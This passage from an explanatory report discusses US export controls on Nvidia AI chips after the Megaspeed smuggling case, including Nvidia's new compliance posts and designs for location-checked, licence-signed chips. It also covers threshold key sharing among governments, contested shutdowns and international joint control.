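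Commerce was also slow to use its own powers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but as of 17 November 2026 Commerce had still not added the company to the Entity List. An Entity List entry restricts other suppliers too, while Nvidia's list covers only Nvidia's own sales. According to RedState, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce "has the pen" on such decisions and claimed that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell also accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings.

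A timed location check might not have helped with the boxes, because a packed chip cannot respond to a landmark. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that customers often leave computers packed for weeks or months before installing them. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". A regulator could require chips to confirm their location within, say, 60 days of delivery. Chips still packed at the deadline would then trigger an alarm without an inspection, although an honest operator waiting for its power supply would need an extension.

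### Nvidia's new compliance posts

The hearings left it unclear who had been responsible for export compliance at Nvidia. According to The Korea Times, lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible, but Teter told them he was not in charge of compliance. Gioino reports that House Republicans, in a summary of an interview with Huang, said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it stopped selling to the company. Two days after the interview, Huang told senators that Teter had stopped the sales because of the blocked inspections.

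Chip suppliers would have to require executives and sales staff to disclose personal relationships with customers, especially customers under investigation. Even if a relationship affects no sale, the people reviewing the customer's orders should know about it.

Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls on 17 November 2026, while Jensen Huang was temporarily out of his job as chief executive. The committee has three directors, led by Suzanne Nora Johnson, and will meet at least four times a year. Nvidia announced that its national security and trade compliance teams would report to the committee and that outside experts would advise it. The company did not immediately answer when asked whether the committee could stop a sale, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*.

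On 30 November, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced three senior posts. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* describes a chief compliance officer for the whole business, a chief security officer and a vice president who will assess national security risks from products and customers. All three will report to Huang. The compliance officer will also report to the board, although Nvidia first said it would be a board committee.

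Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told The Straits Times (*Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*) that it is normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and a board committee. He said it matters who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. If Huang has those powers, the officer may find it hard to block a large order that Huang wants to accept. Nvidia could give the powers to the board committee and let the officer hold a shipment until the committee had decided.

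Huang told the Senate committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that government and industry had to work together. In his opening statement, transcribed by Hendrix, Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". The committee also wants to question Commerce about its part. It has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

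### Who holds the signing key

Whoever holds the key that signs a chip's operating licences controls the chip. One government or the supplier could hold that key, or several parties could each hold part of it.

The simplest arrangement is for one government to control the chips. That government can act quickly, and people know whom to blame if it makes a mistake. But a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, for example, would then depend on a monthly decision by the US government.

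If Nvidia held the key, it could build on its present system, since it already signs the firmware for its chips. Customers might prefer that a company they do business with hold the key rather than a foreign government. But Nvidia would have the same financial interest as it does when it monitors customers. The US government might also be able to order Nvidia to withhold licences, so customers would not be fully protected from political pressure.

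When several parties share control, a threshold signature can require a minimum number of them to agree. Suppose five governments each hold part of the key and any three can together sign a licence. No single government could then issue licences to smugglers or stop the chips.

A chip that stops by default complicates this, because a government can help to stop it just by doing nothing. If *n* parties hold parts of the key and *k* must sign each renewal:

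number of refusals that stops the chips = *n* − *k* + 1

The table applies this to five governments. The last column assumes each government has an independent 2% chance of failing to respond in time, for example because of a technical fault.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Parts of the key a thief must obtain | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
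| 1 | 5 | 1 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 9.6% |

Requiring all five signatures makes theft hardest, but it also lets any one government shut down every chip. With monthly renewals, an accidental failure would happen about once a year. Requiring three signatures protects much better against both accidents and a single government's veto.

Sharing the licence key would also achieve little if Nvidia alone could sign firmware. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the public key that the chip uses to check licences. Nvidia could release new firmware with a different public key or no licence check. The parties sharing the licence key would therefore also need to approve firmware updates and be able to read the code. Petrie and colleagues propose making the whole flexHEG design open source for this reason. They would also keep the circuit that responds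 to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Chandra and colleagues propose giving a much wider group a say. They designed their system for deployed AI agents, but it uses a similar signed licence to release computing power. Supporters and opponents of an agent each contribute amounts of a special currency, and the system calculates each side's support as follows:

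support = (√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + … )²

Each *x* is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units has a support of 36. The supporters win with 20 units against 36 because the formula favours the side with more people. An agent needs a larger margin to start than to keep running, so a small change in opinion does not switch it on and off repeatedly. A separate safety limit overrides the vote.

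This would be difficult to apply to a data centre. The system needs a known group of verified people, but the people who depend on 1,000 chips in Johor could include patients, cloud customers in several countries and possible victims of a cyberattack.

### A contested shutdown

Suppose the operator in Johor says its 1,000 chips missed a location check because of a broken cable, but the regulator does not believe it. The hospital is using 200 of the chips.

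If the US government held the key, BIS would probably decide whether to renew the licences. The law could require a week's notice before a refusal, but a smuggler could use that week to keep the chips running. Under US export rules, a company can appeal many BIS decisions to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the agency, but the decision normally stays in force during the appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. With 30-day licences and one spare, the operator's chips could run for 30 to 60 days without a renewal, so they would stop before a three-month appeal was decided.

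The operator would probably bear the cost of a mistaken shutdown unless a new law provided compensation. At the earlier rate of $336,000 a week for 1,000 idle chips, compensating the operator for seven weeks would cost about as much as a year of employing the ten extra staff that CBO expects BIS to need. Having to pay would make officials more careful, but it might also make them reluctant to act on good evidence.

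If Nvidia held the key, the sale contract would determine the operator's rights. Legal 500 warns that a supplier can already cut off a customer without public notice or a government listing, and advises companies with only one source of advanced chips to prepare for it. Losing chips already in use would be much worse than losing future deliveries. A contract could promise notice, an independent arbitrator and compensation, though a supplier as dominant as Nvidia could probably insist on limiting its liability.

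If five governments shared the power to sign, the operator would need to persuade three of them to keep signing. They might take longer to decide than a single government would, and each could blame the others if the decision proved wrong. They would have to agree in advance on who hears appeals and how to share the cost of compensation.

Money set aside in advance could help under any of these arrangements. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the company running an AI agent posts a bond that it can lose, but its liability is capped if it stays within the authorised limits. A data centre could post a similar bond, which it would lose if its chips were diverted. Whoever controls the key could in turn pay into a fund to compensate owners whose chips it wrongly stopped.

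The hospital needs a quicker remedy than compensation. If the regulator knew which 200 chips were the hospital's, it could keep them running under short licences while an inspector visited. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible built-in rules for flexHEG. These would protect certain work even if the people who set the rules changed their minds, but the device would have to recognise that work reliably.

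### What host countries want

Inspectors cannot work abroad without the host country's cooperation. US agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police, who have legal powers in Singapore that BIS lacks.

Host governments have reasons to help. They want to keep access to American chips, and BIS now considers how well they cooperate when it reviews licence applications for the five countries in the November rule. Their countries can also lose supply when chip suppliers become cautious. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A block that broad affects hospitals and universities as well as smugglers.

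But a host government may also want the income from Chinese customers, and it has its own laws on privacy and trade. It would have good reason to resist a system that let another country shut down its hospitals' computers without consulting it. Cooperation may also be one-sided. Two anonymous sources told the outlets RedState relies on that Washington gave Singapore only limited help in tracing server shipments.

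A fair arrangement would give the host government something in return for its inspectors' work. The host could receive location alarms at the same time as BIS and have a short period to visit the site before anyone stopped the chips. It could also hold one of three parts of the signing key. If two parts were enough to renew a licence, Malaysia and an independent body could keep the Johor chips running despite American objections. The US government might not accept that for its most advanced chips.

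### Joint control under an international agreement

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide a global system into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. They compare this with taxation, where the tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages and auditors later check the accounts. A different body could do each job, so the officials who set the limits would not also judge whether enforcement had worked.

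Their models include the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The first two send inspectors to the countries they cover. Wassenaar has no inspectors. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods but make their own licensing decisions. Wassenaar would be the easiest to copy for chips because no government would have to share control, but copying it would leave the Johor operator dependent on Washington.

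Joint control of an operating licence would go well beyond what these bodies can do, since none of them can switch off equipment inside a member country. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could reach joint control gradually. Companies would first adopt flexHEG to protect their models, and the United States might then require it for exports. Later, a group of states would take over the power to change the rules.

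Before that, the United States would have to give up its key and convince the others that it had not kept a copy. The participants could generate new keys together and inspect the firmware that replaced the old keys. Petrie and colleagues say the devices' supply chain would also need monitoring that satisfied everyone, because a hidden flaw added in the factory could make the shared keys worthless.

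Deciding how many countries must sign each renewal is hardest when an agreement is between only two rivals, such as the United States and China. If both had to sign, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing, but if one signature were enough, each could keep approving its own chips. They could add neutral countries as key holders, but would have to agree on which countries were neutral.

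Two rival countries might begin with devices that only report how chips are used. If a chip signed a statement that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, neither country would need the power to stop the other's computers. Governments would then respond to a violation politically, as they do when nuclear inspectors find one.

Countries without leading AI companies would need a different reason to join. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place its model on flexHEG devices controlled by another state. That state could use the model privately and nobody could revoke its access, while the developer could be confident that the state would not copy the model or remove its safeguards. For Malaysia, this guaranteed access could be worth more than a share in the power to stop other countries' chips.
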